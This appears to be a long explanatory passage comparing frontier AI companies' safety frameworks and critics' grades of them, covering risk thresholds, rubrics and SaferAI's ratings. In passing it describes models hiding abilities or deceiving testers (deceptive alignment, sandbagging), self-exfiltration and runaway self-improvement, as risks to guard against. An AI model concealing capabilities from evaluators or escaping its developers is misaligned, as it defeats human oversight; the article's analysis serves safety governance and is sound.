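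Anderson-Samways and colleagues were more sympathetic about the limits of testing, which they saw as a problem for the whole field. They cited an experiment in which a model gave better answers when the prompt offered it a $300,000 tip, as evidence of how easily a test can understate an ability. Future models might also have an incentive to hide abilities from their testers, a problem they discussed as "deceptive alignment". Anthropic's early ideas for ASL-4 included making an affirmative case that a model would not try to undermine safety measures. The reviewers thought this might be nearly impossible without tests for deception, but they praised Anthropic for demanding it, because a company that must show positive evidence of safety can't rely on tests that merely failed to find danger.

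### How much risk is too much?

Their main complaint was that experts could disagree about whether a given model had reached a threshold, which the government had wanted companies to avoid. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. The tentative threshold for ASL-4 was that AI models had become the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons.

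Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed borrowing numbers from other dangerous industries, where regulators set a "societal risk" tolerance, the highest acceptable frequency of an accident that kills many people. In the 2016 survey they used, by Flamberg and colleagues, the maximum tolerance for accidents with at least 1,000 deaths (roughly Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe) ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The British Health and Safety Executive set the first figure and later made it ten times stricter. The second applies to hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic and may be unrealistically strict for many of them. Regulators often also define a "broadly acceptable" level about a hundred times lower than the maximum.

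They then estimated where Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold would fall:

1. For AI to become the primary source of biological risk, it would have to add about as much risk as already exists without it.
2. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths, without AI, was above 1%.
3. The threshold would therefore be at about one catastrophe per 100 years.
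4. The loosest tolerance in the survey is one per 10,000 years, which is 100 times stricter.

One tentative suggestion was that companies set ASL-4 within the range of maximum risk tolerances and ASL-3 a hundred times lower. At the loosest tolerance in that range, a model would reach ASL-4 if it was expected to cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 years, and ASL-3 if the expected rate was once in a million years.

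The comparison is less fair to Anthropic than it appears. Industrial tolerances normally apply to a plant with its safety systems running, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues apply theirs to a model before any safeguards are added. A low threshold makes sense there, because crossing it triggers the safeguards. But it means the hundredfold gap partly reflects the difference between risk with safeguards and risk without them.

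The numbers also seem unlikely to remove the vagueness. No test of a chatbot can distinguish a risk of one catastrophe every million years from a risk of one every hundred thousand. Two experts who disagree about whether a model "substantially" raises the risk would disagree just as much about its annual probability of disaster. If the threshold were one catastrophe every million years, it would be hard to prove that any capable model falls below it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues accept that very low probabilities are hard to measure and recommend using qualitative thresholds as well. They ultimately want a government or industry body to set the standard, partly because a strict threshold at one company achieves little if its competitors ignore it.

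Their argument against relative thresholds holds up better, and it doesn't depend on a particular number. If progress in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI could also add 10% a year before reaching ASL-4. If better biosecurity lowered the non-AI risk, a model could reach ASL-4 without changing. Estimates of the baseline also vary, so a company could pick the one that suits it. A threshold based on added risk avoids these problems.

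### Asking whether the framework would work

Both reviews of the British list measured companies against a government's recommendations. In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues published a rubric for grading how well a framework serves the purpose of those recommendations. The first of its three categories, effectiveness, is whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Adherence is whether the company will follow it, and assurance is whether outsiders have good reason to believe either. The categories contain seven criteria, and 21 indicators make the criteria more concrete.

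| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would it keep risks acceptable? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| | Robustness | Would it still work if circumstances changed or an assumption failed? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company keep its commitments? | Difficulty of the commitments, competence, resources |
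| | Compliance | Are staff likely to follow it? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| | Empowerment | Can the people responsible do their job? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationale |
| | External scrutiny | Do outsiders check it? | Expert review, compliance audits |

Some clauses in the frameworks fit these criteria easily. Anthropic's buffer between its tests and the danger is a safety margin. Its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause relates to feasibility. OpenAI's promise to have independent third parties audit its results belongs under external scrutiny.

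Graders give a framework one of six grades on each criterion, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The paper's sample table shows what a finished assessment might look like, but the frameworks in it are hypothetical.

The rubric differs most clearly from a checklist when a framework's thresholds are badly chosen. Suppose a company defines its thresholds precisely, attaches safeguards to each, promises to pause and publishes everything, but sets the thresholds so high that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon without reaching one. The framework would get most of the 14 points for responsible scaling on the British list, but it should get an F for credibility under the rubric, however well it does on transparency.

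It is hard for a grader to know whether a framework's thresholds are too high. AI had not caused a catastrophe of the kind these frameworks address, so there was no record of which frameworks prevented one. The available empirical evidence covered only parts of the problem, such as how often a filter blocks a harmful request. For the rest, a grade for credibility was mostly an expert's opinion about an argument.

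### Who does the grading

Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to apply the rubric, including surveys and Delphi studies. In a survey, experts read the framework and grade it independently. This takes little effort and can include many people, but everyone works from the public text and nobody has to defend a grade. In a Delphi study, experts grade the framework, see or discuss the group's answers, and grade again. Someone who has noticed a loophole can point it out to the others, but the process takes longer and there is some risk that people drift towards the majority view. The Leverhulme group used a somewhat similar process, with independent scores and opportunities for discussion.

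In an audit, a smaller group examines the company using non-public information. Only an audit is well suited to the criteria on adherence. A framework can name the team in charge of testing, but an outside reader can't tell whether that team has enough staff and computing power, or whether its manager would suffer for delaying a launch. Survey respondents would have to infer these things from the text, which would favor companies that write well.

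Audits have since drawn the most interest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that third parties rigorously assess the leading companies' safety and security practices, using non-public information. Anderljung, one of the rubric's three authors, also contributed to that proposal.

### Adding up the grades

Seven grades are awkward to compare, and readers will want a single one. Alaga and colleagues warn against simply taking the average. Let A be worth 5 points and F 0, and suppose a framework gets an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on the other five. Its average is

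(5 × 5 + 2 × 0) / 7 = 25 / 7 ≈ 3.6

That average is closer to a B than to a C, for a framework that the company would follow faithfully and well-informed auditors would scrutinize, but that would not work. The American grade-point scale, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses, has the same problem. It counts an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, so the same seven grades would average about 2.9, just under a B.

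Giving effectiveness more weight lowers the framework's score only gradually. If effectiveness counts for half of the total, the framework still gets 2.5 out of 5. For the score to fall below an E, which is worth 1 point, effectiveness would have to count for more than 80% of the total, and the other five criteria would hardly matter.

Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores instead. Any F then makes the product zero, so the framework in the example scores zero. This fits the categories, since a framework improves safety only if it is effective and the company follows it.

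But weights do not work in a product the way they do in an average. For scores x₁ to x₇ and weights w₁ to w₇,

(w₁x₁)(w₂x₂)…(w₇x₇) = (w₁w₂…w₇)(x₁x₂…x₇)

The first bracket on the right is the same number for every framework, so it scales every total by the same factor and can never change their order. For example, with only two criteria, one framework might score 4 on effectiveness and 2 on adherence, and another 2 and 4, so both have a product of 8. If effectiveness gets a weight of 3, both totals become 24 (12 × 2 and 6 × 4), and the frameworks are still tied.

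To make one criterion count for more, the grader has to use an exponent. If the grader squares effectiveness, the totals become 4² × 2 = 32 and 2² × 4 = 16, and the more effective framework scores higher.

Multiplying the grades has its own drawback, because an F for external scrutiny then counts exactly the same as an F for credibility. Weighting the grades with positive exponents doesn't help, since zero to any positive power is zero. A framework with six As and one F would tie with a framework that failed everything. A grader could avoid this by making F worth 1 and A worth 6, but then the order of the frameworks can change. With F at zero, one A and one F (5 × 0 = 0) score lower than two Es (1 × 1 = 1). With F at 1, they score higher (6 × 1 = 6 against 2 × 2 = 4). An average would rank the two frameworks the same way on both scales. Publishing the seven grades separately is less convenient,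 but it avoids a ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

### Limits of the rubric, and its use since

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge several limitations, including weighting. The criteria may not cover everything that matters. Many of them, especially credibility, are hard to measure objectively, and applying them takes expertise in AI safety that few people have. Graders may also struggle to tell six levels of quality apart. It is easy to see when a framework omits audits, but the choice between a C and a D for robustness is subjective. And because the criteria are abstract, a company can't tell from a poor grade alone what to change, whereas a company that fails an item on the British list at least knows which item it failed.

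These limitations may explain why, as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published grades for a real framework under this rubric. Reviewers who graded real frameworks wrote their own criteria. The Federation of American Scientists used nine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), used 65 weighted criteria, and the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index had four indicators for frameworks. Grades under one set of criteria can't be converted into grades under another, so the rubric has not become the common standard it could have been.

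The question behind it has had more success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, asked it of five frameworks without grading them. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the companies have no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk and fall short of the risk assessment standards in mature fields, even though the worst accident in those fields is far less severe than human extinction. Under the rubric, this would be a very low grade for effectiveness, which more transparency or better compliance would not raise.

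*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) treats adherence separately. It argues that outsiders should check whether a company follows its own framework, and credits Alaga and colleagues among those who had recommended such checks. It leaves the adequacy of the frameworks to a different kind of review, so a company could pass every compliance review with a framework that deserves an F for credibility. The division is practical because a reviewer with access to the company's records can establish whether it ran a test on time, while experts may disagree for years about whether the test was good enough.

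## Which framework did side-by-side readers think stronger?

Most people who compared the frameworks in essays and forum posts gave no grades, and they reached no consensus on whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's was better. They tended to prefer OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) for its testing schedule, its rules on who decides, and its plain writing. They usually preferred Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on protecting model weights, publishing test results, and controlling models used inside the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) had few admirers, and both critics who compared it with the other two called it weak and unambitious.

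These readers worked from the published texts, so anyone can check their verdicts against the clauses. Some hold up much better than others.

### How often to test

SaferAI made the most direct case for OpenAI. In January 2024 it sent the company a list of five ways the PF improved on the RSP and ten suggestions for improving the PF further, and posted the document on the forum LessWrong. The first improvement listed was OpenAI's shorter interval between tests.

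SaferAI cited research by Olsson and colleagues on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI inferred that something else could change a model's risk over a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's schedule "potentially unsafe".

The argument depends more on the inference than on the evidence. The table below gives the number of tests certain to take place while an ability is emerging.

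| Ability emerges over | OpenAI (every 2x) | Anthropic (every 4x) | Google DeepMind (every 6x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x growth | At least 2 tests | At least 1 | Possibly none |
| 3x growth | At least 1 | Possibly none | Possibly none |

Anthropic would have tested at least once while a capability emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A capability that emerged over a threefold increase could fall between two of its tests, but SaferAI gave no example of one, and Anthropic's separate rule of testing every three months might catch it anyway.

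The fivefold figure is a bigger problem for Anthropic's safety buffer, which SaferAI did not discuss. An ability that emerges over a fivefold increase would not yet have begun to appear in a model still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so Anthropic's test would have to detect an earlier sign of it. Anthropic also wrote that higher safety levels might require testing at every doubling, so it did not dispute that shorter intervals are safer.

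SaferAI called OpenAI's shorter testing interval wiser "if they're able to stick to it". Mowshowitz, in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, cited outside estimates that getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could take as many as eight rounds of tests, or perhaps closer to four, each with a pause in training. He doubted that OpenAI would do even four.

### Who can stop a model

SaferAI also liked OpenAI's plans for a dedicated Preparedness team, an advisory group, safety drills and a board that could overrule the chief executive. SaferAI compared this setup to "high reliability organisations", which successfully manage dangerous and complex systems.

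The PF supports each of these points, although the yearly drills are only a "recommended minimum". The contrast with Anthropic is smaller than SaferAI's list suggests. Anthropic promised to test its internal safety procedures, including the procedure for pausing training, and to have a Responsible Scaling Officer report to the board every quarter. Its board had to approve changes to the policy and would see test results. But the policy did not say that the board could reverse a particular decision, so OpenAI's written rule was stronger.

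Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, welcomed that rule too. OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated its chief executive a month before the PF came out, and the rule gave it a milder option than dismissal. But he worried that nobody below the board could block a risky step. He wanted any such step to require approval from the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. He cited the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but had no veto.

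Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, praised the framework in his post *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* but recommended a narrower change, giving vetoes to the chair of the advisory group and the head of the Preparedness team. SaferAI suggested adding outsiders to the advisory group. The framework's text supports their concerns about the group, since it says that OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and can decide without them, and that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

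SaferAI's last two points in OpenAI's favour were forecasting and the search for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. OpenAI promised to keep assessing whether it needed new risk categories, but it gave few details of how. Its sample scorecard rates unknown unknowns "low", which is hard to make sense of. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's passage on the subject when he reviewed the PF, but in June 2024 he wrote, incorrectly, that unknown unknowns were missing from all three frameworks.

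Anthropic also promised to predict a model's capabilities before each training run, but only to inform people such as its executives and board. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach "high" risk, it must have stronger security in place by the time the model gets there. SaferAI praised OpenAI's research on scaling trends but did not mention this requirement, which supports its verdict better than the research does.

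### From abilities to harm

SaferAI's first recommendation was for OpenAI to state how much harm each capability level implies. The Preparedness Framework describes what a model can do at each level, but not how likely that is to cause a disaster or how bad the disaster would be.

SaferAI illustrated the missing step with a model rated "high" for biological weapons. In one scenario, an employee leaks the model and a terrorist uses it to create a new threat that kills 1% of the population. OpenAI could estimate the chance of a leak from data on similar software companies and ask experts about the rest. SaferAI thought even a range as wide as 0.1% to 1% would be useful. One percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, so if the whole scenario had a probability in that range, expected deaths would be between 80,000 and 800,000. The estimate is very rough, but even its lower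 end would justify expensive precautions.

The objection describes the text accurately and applies equally to Anthropic's first policy. SaferAI conceded that the first attempts would be noisy but expected later ones to improve with practice, as they had in the nuclear industry. But nuclear engineers have operating records to learn from, and nobody had comparable data on AI-assisted terrorism.

SaferAI also wanted most thresholds lowered. It wrote that nobody should be allowed to train a model under OpenAI's current security if the model can help an undergraduate make a bioweapon. Taken literally, the PF prohibited this by requiring stronger security for such a model. But OpenAI did not commit to specific measures, so SaferAI had good reason to doubt that the security would be enough.

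Here SaferAI borrowed Anthropic's wording, which specifies who should be unable to steal a model. SaferAI proposed that only state-sponsored attackers should be able to steal a model rated "medium", and that nobody, including a state prepared to spend billions, should be able to steal one rated "high". This was more than Anthropic had promised, since the RSP's ASL-3 standard would only make theft expensive for a state.

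SaferAI also recommended that OpenAI adopt Anthropic's promise to publish test results where possible and its three-month testing rule. It recommended the rule because new prompting and fine-tuning methods can make a model more dangerous after release. OpenAI had partly addressed this problem by promising to test after training as well as during it, and one of its worked examples begins with the discovery of a much better prompting technique. But it set no deadline for retesting, so the recommendation still made sense.

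### Nine criteria

The critical article in METR's index is the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, which Titus wrote in 2024 in response to a request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. Titus drew nine criteria from those frameworks and from METR's original post on the idea, and gave a verdict on each criterion but did not combine them into an overall score.

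| Criterion | Anthropic's RSP | OpenAI's PF |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Covers the range of catastrophic risks | Misuse and autonomy, but not persuasion | Four categories and a search for unknown risks |
| 2. States acceptable risk as likelihood and severity | No | No |
| 3. Defines and quantifies thresholds | Too loosely | Too loosely |
| 4. Describes its tests in detail | Impressive on autonomy, thin on misuse | Gives a mock scorecard |
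| 5. Commits to safeguards in advance | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Has safeguards that would work | Security too weak against states | Lets a model come too close to escaping |
| 7. Has governance to enforce its promises | Good, but weakened by the emergency exception | Good |
| 8. Provides for regular updates | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Publishes results and methods | Yes, where possible | No commitment |

In Titus's comparison, OpenAI does better on the first criterion and perhaps the seventh, while Anthropic does better on the fourth and ninth. Titus did not name a winner. The article describes both frameworks as better than having none, but too vague and not cautious enough.

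Both texts omit the second criterion. Each company says how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, but neither says what probability of such a disaster it would accept.

The verdict on the third criterion is fair for misuse. Titus points out that reasonable people will disagree about when a model "substantially" raises a risk or gives "meaningfully improved" help. But both frameworks include some numbers. Anthropic's trigger for autonomy is a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, and OpenAI's example for its "medium" cybersecurity grade is a doubling of a hacker's productivity. Titus also warns against demanding too many numbers, because a company might follow an obsolete checklist instead of using its judgement.

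On the fourth criterion, readers judged OpenAI's sample tests very differently. One test has trained biologists write instructions for making a biological agent and compares how well they do with a search engine alone and with a search engine plus GPT. Wasil praised it as a concrete example. Titus saw only a mock evaluation that did not look like a complete set of procedures. Mowshowitz mentioned a biologist who called the proposed process nonsense, but thought this too harsh because OpenAI had not meant anyone to run the tests as written. OpenAI labels the whole scorecard illustrative, so Titus's reading is closest to the text.

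The fifth verdict seems generous to OpenAI, since most of the safeguards it lists are only examples.

Titus's argument on the sixth criterion is the most interesting. One of OpenAI's definitions of "critical" autonomy is a model that can "self-exfiltrate", or copy itself out of the company despite its security. Safeguards do little once a model can escape, so Titus would forbid OpenAI from training or possessing anything close to that threshold. The Federation of American Scientists argues against Anthropic that if access to a model makes catastrophe substantially more likely, its developer should make theft by anyone, including states, unlikely. Both points follow directly from the text, although few companies could afford that level of security.

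Anthropic's emergency exception is narrower than Titus suggests under the seventh criterion. Titus warns that Anthropic could loosen its rules whenever it can point to a competitor it considers reckless, but the exception also requires that the competitor be likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, that AI be useful in defending against it, and that Anthropic consult governments. The criticism is still partly right, because Anthropic would judge whether these conditions hold.

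More broadly, the article objects that no company can deal with some of these risks alone. Titus compares them to climate change, where the damage comes from everyone's combined emissions. Voluntary frameworks might even make matters worse if they make regulation seem less urgent to politicians.

### Catastrophe below "Critical"

The most serious criticism of the PF was that a model could cause a catastrophe without ever being graded "critical", the only grade at which OpenAI's rules restrict further development.

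*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of cybersecurity, where one of the two routes to "critical" requires a model to find and build working exploits of every severity in all software projects without human help. Mowshowitz would replace "all" with "a substantial percentage", since a model that could break into a large share of the world's software would already be a disaster if someone stole it. He thought the "high" and "critical" grades for biological weapons were nearly the same, because billions of people could probably get through an introductory biology course in six months with a chatbot's help.

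OpenAI nearly concedes the point. It explains the "high" grade for biological and similar weapons by saying that a model that lets people with basic training make them "requires drastic action". Mowshowitz was "happy we can talk price", though his position was far from OpenAI's.

Wasil worried about OpenAI using its models internally. OpenAI rates a model "high" for autonomy if it can do open-ended machine learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. Wasil saw a substantial chance that using such a model internally would set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He asked OpenAI to lower the threshold or explain how it would prevent this.

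A footnote in the PF supports him. OpenAI defines deployment there as releasing a technology "for external impact", so its limit on deployment does not cover use by its own staff. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures explicitly cover internal use. They include keeping logs for at least 30 days and monitoring them for harmful use or unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. This is one of the clearest differences between the two texts, and it favours Anthropic.

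OpenAI's thresholds were not always higher. Anthropic's second policy, for instance, set a threshold for automated research (replacing an entry-level researcher) that seems closer to OpenAI's "critical" than to its "high".

### Safeguards that only pass the test

SaferAI, Wasil and Mowshowitz all worried about how OpenAI might lower a model's second grade, the one after safeguards.

SaferAI described how this could go wrong. If a model fails a test late in training, OpenAI could go back to the last saved version, adjust the training data and continue until the model passes. The model may still have the dangerous knowledge, because late changes to training tend to be shallow. Doing only the minimum needed to pass would also favour models that do worse on tests than in real use, perhaps because they are deceiving their testers. The model could also end up just below the threshold in every category,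 which might be more dangerous than exceeding it in one. SaferAI hoped for better methods, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model or predicting it before training, but conceded that these methods still needed research.

Wasil wanted OpenAI to give examples of adequate safeguards and to state openly that training a model against the tests until it passes does not count as one. Mowshowitz found a possible example of this problem in the sample scorecard, where safeguards reduce a model's persuasiveness on political subjects. If the model has only learned to refuse political requests, it can still persuade people on other subjects.

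OpenAI protected against this in part by promising to test the safeguarded model under the worst conditions it knew of, and by basing its security on the grade before safeguards. But nothing in the text rules out the shallow fix. Anthropic's policy handles the problem better because a model's safety level depends on its underlying abilities, so teaching the model to refuse does not lower its level.

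For "critical" models, Mowshowitz rejected the second grade: "You do not get to count your mitigations anymore, unless those mitigations are continuous." A model that can persuade almost anyone of anything, or escape onto the internet, could do so during training, before anyone has added a safeguard. OpenAI's rule that it must first reasonably assure itself of safety did not satisfy him, because he thought the decision too important to leave to judgement in the moment. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still relies on safeguards for models that reach "critical" during development.

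### Clarity and tone

Wasil gave nearly as much attention to how the companies wrote as to what they promised, because he expected busy policymakers to skim. He preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" because it makes readers wonder what there is to prepare for, whereas "Responsible Scaling Policy" implies that companies can scale responsibly. He found the RSP's style corporate and felt that Anthropic was trying to convince him it was a serious company. He was about 80% confident that policymakers and other non-experts would find OpenAI's text much clearer, and suggested testing this by having policymakers summarise each document after reading it for an hour.

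Wasil admitted that this verdict is a matter of taste. OpenAI opens by stating that research on catastrophic risk has fallen "far short" of what is needed, but Anthropic also suggested that it did not have everything under control when it wrote that it was building the airplane while flying it.

Wasil preferred Anthropic's policy on two points of substance. He wanted the PF to commit OpenAI to protecting its models from theft by specified attackers. He also wanted OpenAI to respond to a model's general ability as well as its individual skills, because a model that can design a new biological weapon would probably still have dangerous scientific reasoning even if OpenAI trained it not to design weapons. Anthropic's levels suit that approach because each covers the whole model. But Anthropic still decides the level by testing for particular abilities, so the difference is smaller than Wasil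 suggests.

### Google DeepMind beside the other two

Zach Stein-Perlman, who also graded AI companies on his website AI Lab Watch, wondered in his first reaction, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, whether the FSF belonged in the same class as the other two. His full review is called *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*. He noted that Google DeepMind uses the word "aim" a lot and never uses "commit".

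His main objection was that Google DeepMind had not matched its safeguards to its dangerous capabilities, and the text supports him. He also found no promise to publish test results, no outside checks beyond an intention to explore them, and no mention of testing after release. He thought six of the seven capability levels would be a very big deal in ordinary terms, but he declined to call them too high, because whether a threshold is too high depends on what the company does when a model reaches it.

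He was also surprised that Google DeepMind, given Google's reputation, placed its current security at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Some staff would still be able to access the weights alone at every level below the top one. Almost a year earlier, Anthropic had said it was introducing a rule requiring two people for access, although it had not announced that the rule was in place.

A senior member of Google DeepMind's staff replied in the comments:

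- The three-month testing rule did cover models already in use, and the wording was poor.
- "Deployment" meant external release unless otherwise stated.
- The security section concentrated on access to weights because Google already had many of the other recommended protections, such as a programme against insider threats.
- The framework dealt with misuse first because misuse seemed likely to appear before models that act against people.
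- The company wanted to try out the framework before making firm commitments, and was already testing its models for dangerous abilities.

The first reply resolves the complaint about testing after release. The last reply is a reasonable excuse for a new kind of document, but it amounts to an admission that the main criticism is correct. Anthropic and OpenAI had made commitments despite the same uncertainty.

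Mowshowitz agreed with Stein-Perlman's overall judgement a month later. His *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* also compares thresholds and finds several of Google DeepMind's lowest levels about as alarming as OpenAI's highest. He was right about autonomy, where a model that rents hardware and runs copies of itself would be "critical" under the PF. He was less accurate about biology, where Google DeepMind's level is at least as close to OpenAI's "high". He also credited Google DeepMind with a promise to halt work until its safeguards are ready, but the text allows it to use "additional protocols" instead.

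He wished the FSF had included persuasion, which Google DeepMind had tested for in Gemini 1.5. One commenter defended the omission because research ability, autonomy and cyberattacks seemed much more likely than persuasion to lead to extreme harm in the next few years.

The FSF did come out ahead of the PF in one respect, because it applies to all of Google. OpenAI shared its models with Microsoft, which the PF did not bind, and Mowshowitz called this a giant hole. The PF has no provision for this, whereas Anthropic's policy requires contracts with companies that distribute its models to impose the same or similar safety measures.

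### A gap or a bad threshold?

At the end of his review, Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's policy "promising" and OpenAI's "unpromising". Wasil objected in the comments that the documents were not that different. He argued that OpenAI had at least tried to say what it would do about models that could replicate or do AI research on their own, while Anthropic had avoided the hardest question by leaving ASL-4 undefined. He thought it unfair to reward a company for that.

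Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic's ASL-3 rules were reasonable and OpenAI's thresholds were not, and that Anthropic had acknowledged the gap in its policy. He thought a first version with a gap could still lead to a very good second version, but saw less hope for a policy whose thresholds were far too high. He also stressed that Anthropic's rules covered internal use. However, he accepted that it was fair to describe the RSP as having few hard commitments and lacking its most important part.

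Another commenter questioned an assumption behind the argument, saying that companies would probably use such models internally whatever their frameworks said, and that careful countermeasures might keep the risk below 5%. Wasil doubted that a company racing its competitors would take enough care.

Anthropic's text gives Stein-Perlman some support that he did not use. The company had promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so it could not train one while ASL-4 was undefined without breaking that promise. But it had promised nothing about how strict the definition would be, and Wasil expected to find Anthropic's thresholds too high as well. In May 2024, the choice between the two frameworks depended largely on whether a reader trusted Anthropic to write the missing definition well.

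## How did SaferAI score the companies?

SaferAI published ratings of AI companies in October 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. Anthropic came first each time, with 44%, 35% and 34% of the available points. OpenAI finished one or two percentage points behind it in both 2025 rounds. Google DeepMind dropped from second place to fourth and then fifth. No company has come close to full marks, mainly because SaferAI compares them with how industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk.

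### The first ratings

SaferAI compared two frameworks in January 2024 without scoring them. In October it graded six companies from 0 to 5. Chow reported that SaferAI's researchers looked at how each company searched its models for flaws, modelled threats and planned to reduce the risks. They did not attack any models themselves, although the first version of Chow's article said they had.

SaferAI's first round of ratings covered all of the companies' public documents, including safety frameworks, research papers and the system cards published with their models, according to SaferAI's December 2025 paper (Stelling et al.). A company could therefore earn points without a framework, which helped Meta and Mistral.

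*Towards quantitative AI risk management*, a LessWrong post, describes how such pieces should fit together. In its proposal, a developer starts with the risks already in the literature and adds any that its testers find by "open-ended red teaming", which means attacking a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. It turns these risks into scenarios detailed enough to estimate how likely and how severe each one is. It then decides how much risk it will accept and works backwards to the capability thresholds and safeguards that would keep it within that limit.

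| Company | Score out of 5, October 2024 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 | Moderate |
| Google DeepMind | About 1.4 | Weak |
| OpenAI | Slightly below Google DeepMind | Weak |
| Meta | 0.7 | Very weak |
| Mistral AI | Above 0 | Very weak |
| xAI | 0 | Very weak |

Chow gave exact scores for Anthropic and xAI, and the other figures follow from coverage of the second round. TIME put Meta's 2024 score at 14%, or 0.7 out of 5. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta, which is about 1.4. According to TIME, OpenAI overtook Google only in 2025, and xAI and Meta improved most. Meta gained 8 points, so OpenAI, which reached 33% in 2025, should have scored at least 25% in 2024, or 1.25 out of 5. If these reports are all accurate, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had very close scores in 2024.

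xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management. Campos told Chow he hoped the company would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could raise the grade. xAI released a draft framework four months later.

SaferAI designed the ratings to be compatible with the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process. Its main funders were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings, saying of the companies that "we can't let them grade their own homework". Two months later he was on the panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, so the two ratings were not entirely separate.

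### Anthropic loses ground

Anthropic replaced its policy thirteen days after the first ratings came out. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced", but SaferAI's Henry Papadatos called it weaker and vaguer.

His main example was the autonomy threshold, which no longer had a 50% pass mark on a list of tasks. Papadatos also objected that Anthropic now described what its safeguards should achieve and promised to show later that they had achieved it, instead of naming the measures in advance. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

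The criticism is fair but overstates how precise the first policy was. The 50% rule was unusual in having a number, and another passage suggested that the tasks were only illustrative. The threshold for biological weapons had always depended on the word "substantially". The new threshold also gave a figure for a "dramatic" acceleration of AI development, about a thousandfold increase in a year.

A LessWrong commenter made a similar complaint under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, adding that employees would now design the tests as they went and send a report to the chief executive, who has strong reasons to release the model. Under the first policy, the company had less room to choose a test that its model would pass.

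By July 2025, Anthropic's score had fallen from 44% to 35%. TIME attributes part of the fall to a change Anthropic made days before releasing its Claude 4 models. The company dropped a commitment to have protection against insider threats in place by the time it released models of that calibre. Campos called this "very bad process". Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's other rules if it can loosen one days before it takes effect.

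### Sixty-five criteria

For the July 2025 round, SaferAI replaced its 0-to-5 scale with 65 criteria, each scored as a percentage. Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. No company received a label better than "weak".

The criteria fall into four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and scenarios of how they could cause harm.
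- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company accepts and the thresholds it derives from that.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards on use, protection against models that escape control, and monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object, and who checks.

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject and 50% if it covers the subject in a structured way but leaves important gaps. SaferAI scores "we may consider" lower than "we will" because a company that says only that it may consider something has promised very little.

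SaferAI now also scored only the frameworks, which hurt companies that publish a lot of research but commit to little. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This was true, but SaferAI had left those efforts out deliberately. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. First, a research paper may describe something a company did once and then abandoned. For example, Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but SaferAI could not tell whether it still did any. Second, large companies publish more than small ones. Third, system cards vary in detail even within one company.

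Campos accepted that Google did some good safety research, and attributed its low score to its lack of solid commitments. He also called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". SaferAI's method scores only frameworks, so neither the research nor the release should have affected Google DeepMind's score.

xAI is a clearer case of the same problem. Its framework promised to share test results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Stelling and colleagues mention this themselves as a reason not to read the scores as a measure of what companies do.

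### From a sentence to a score

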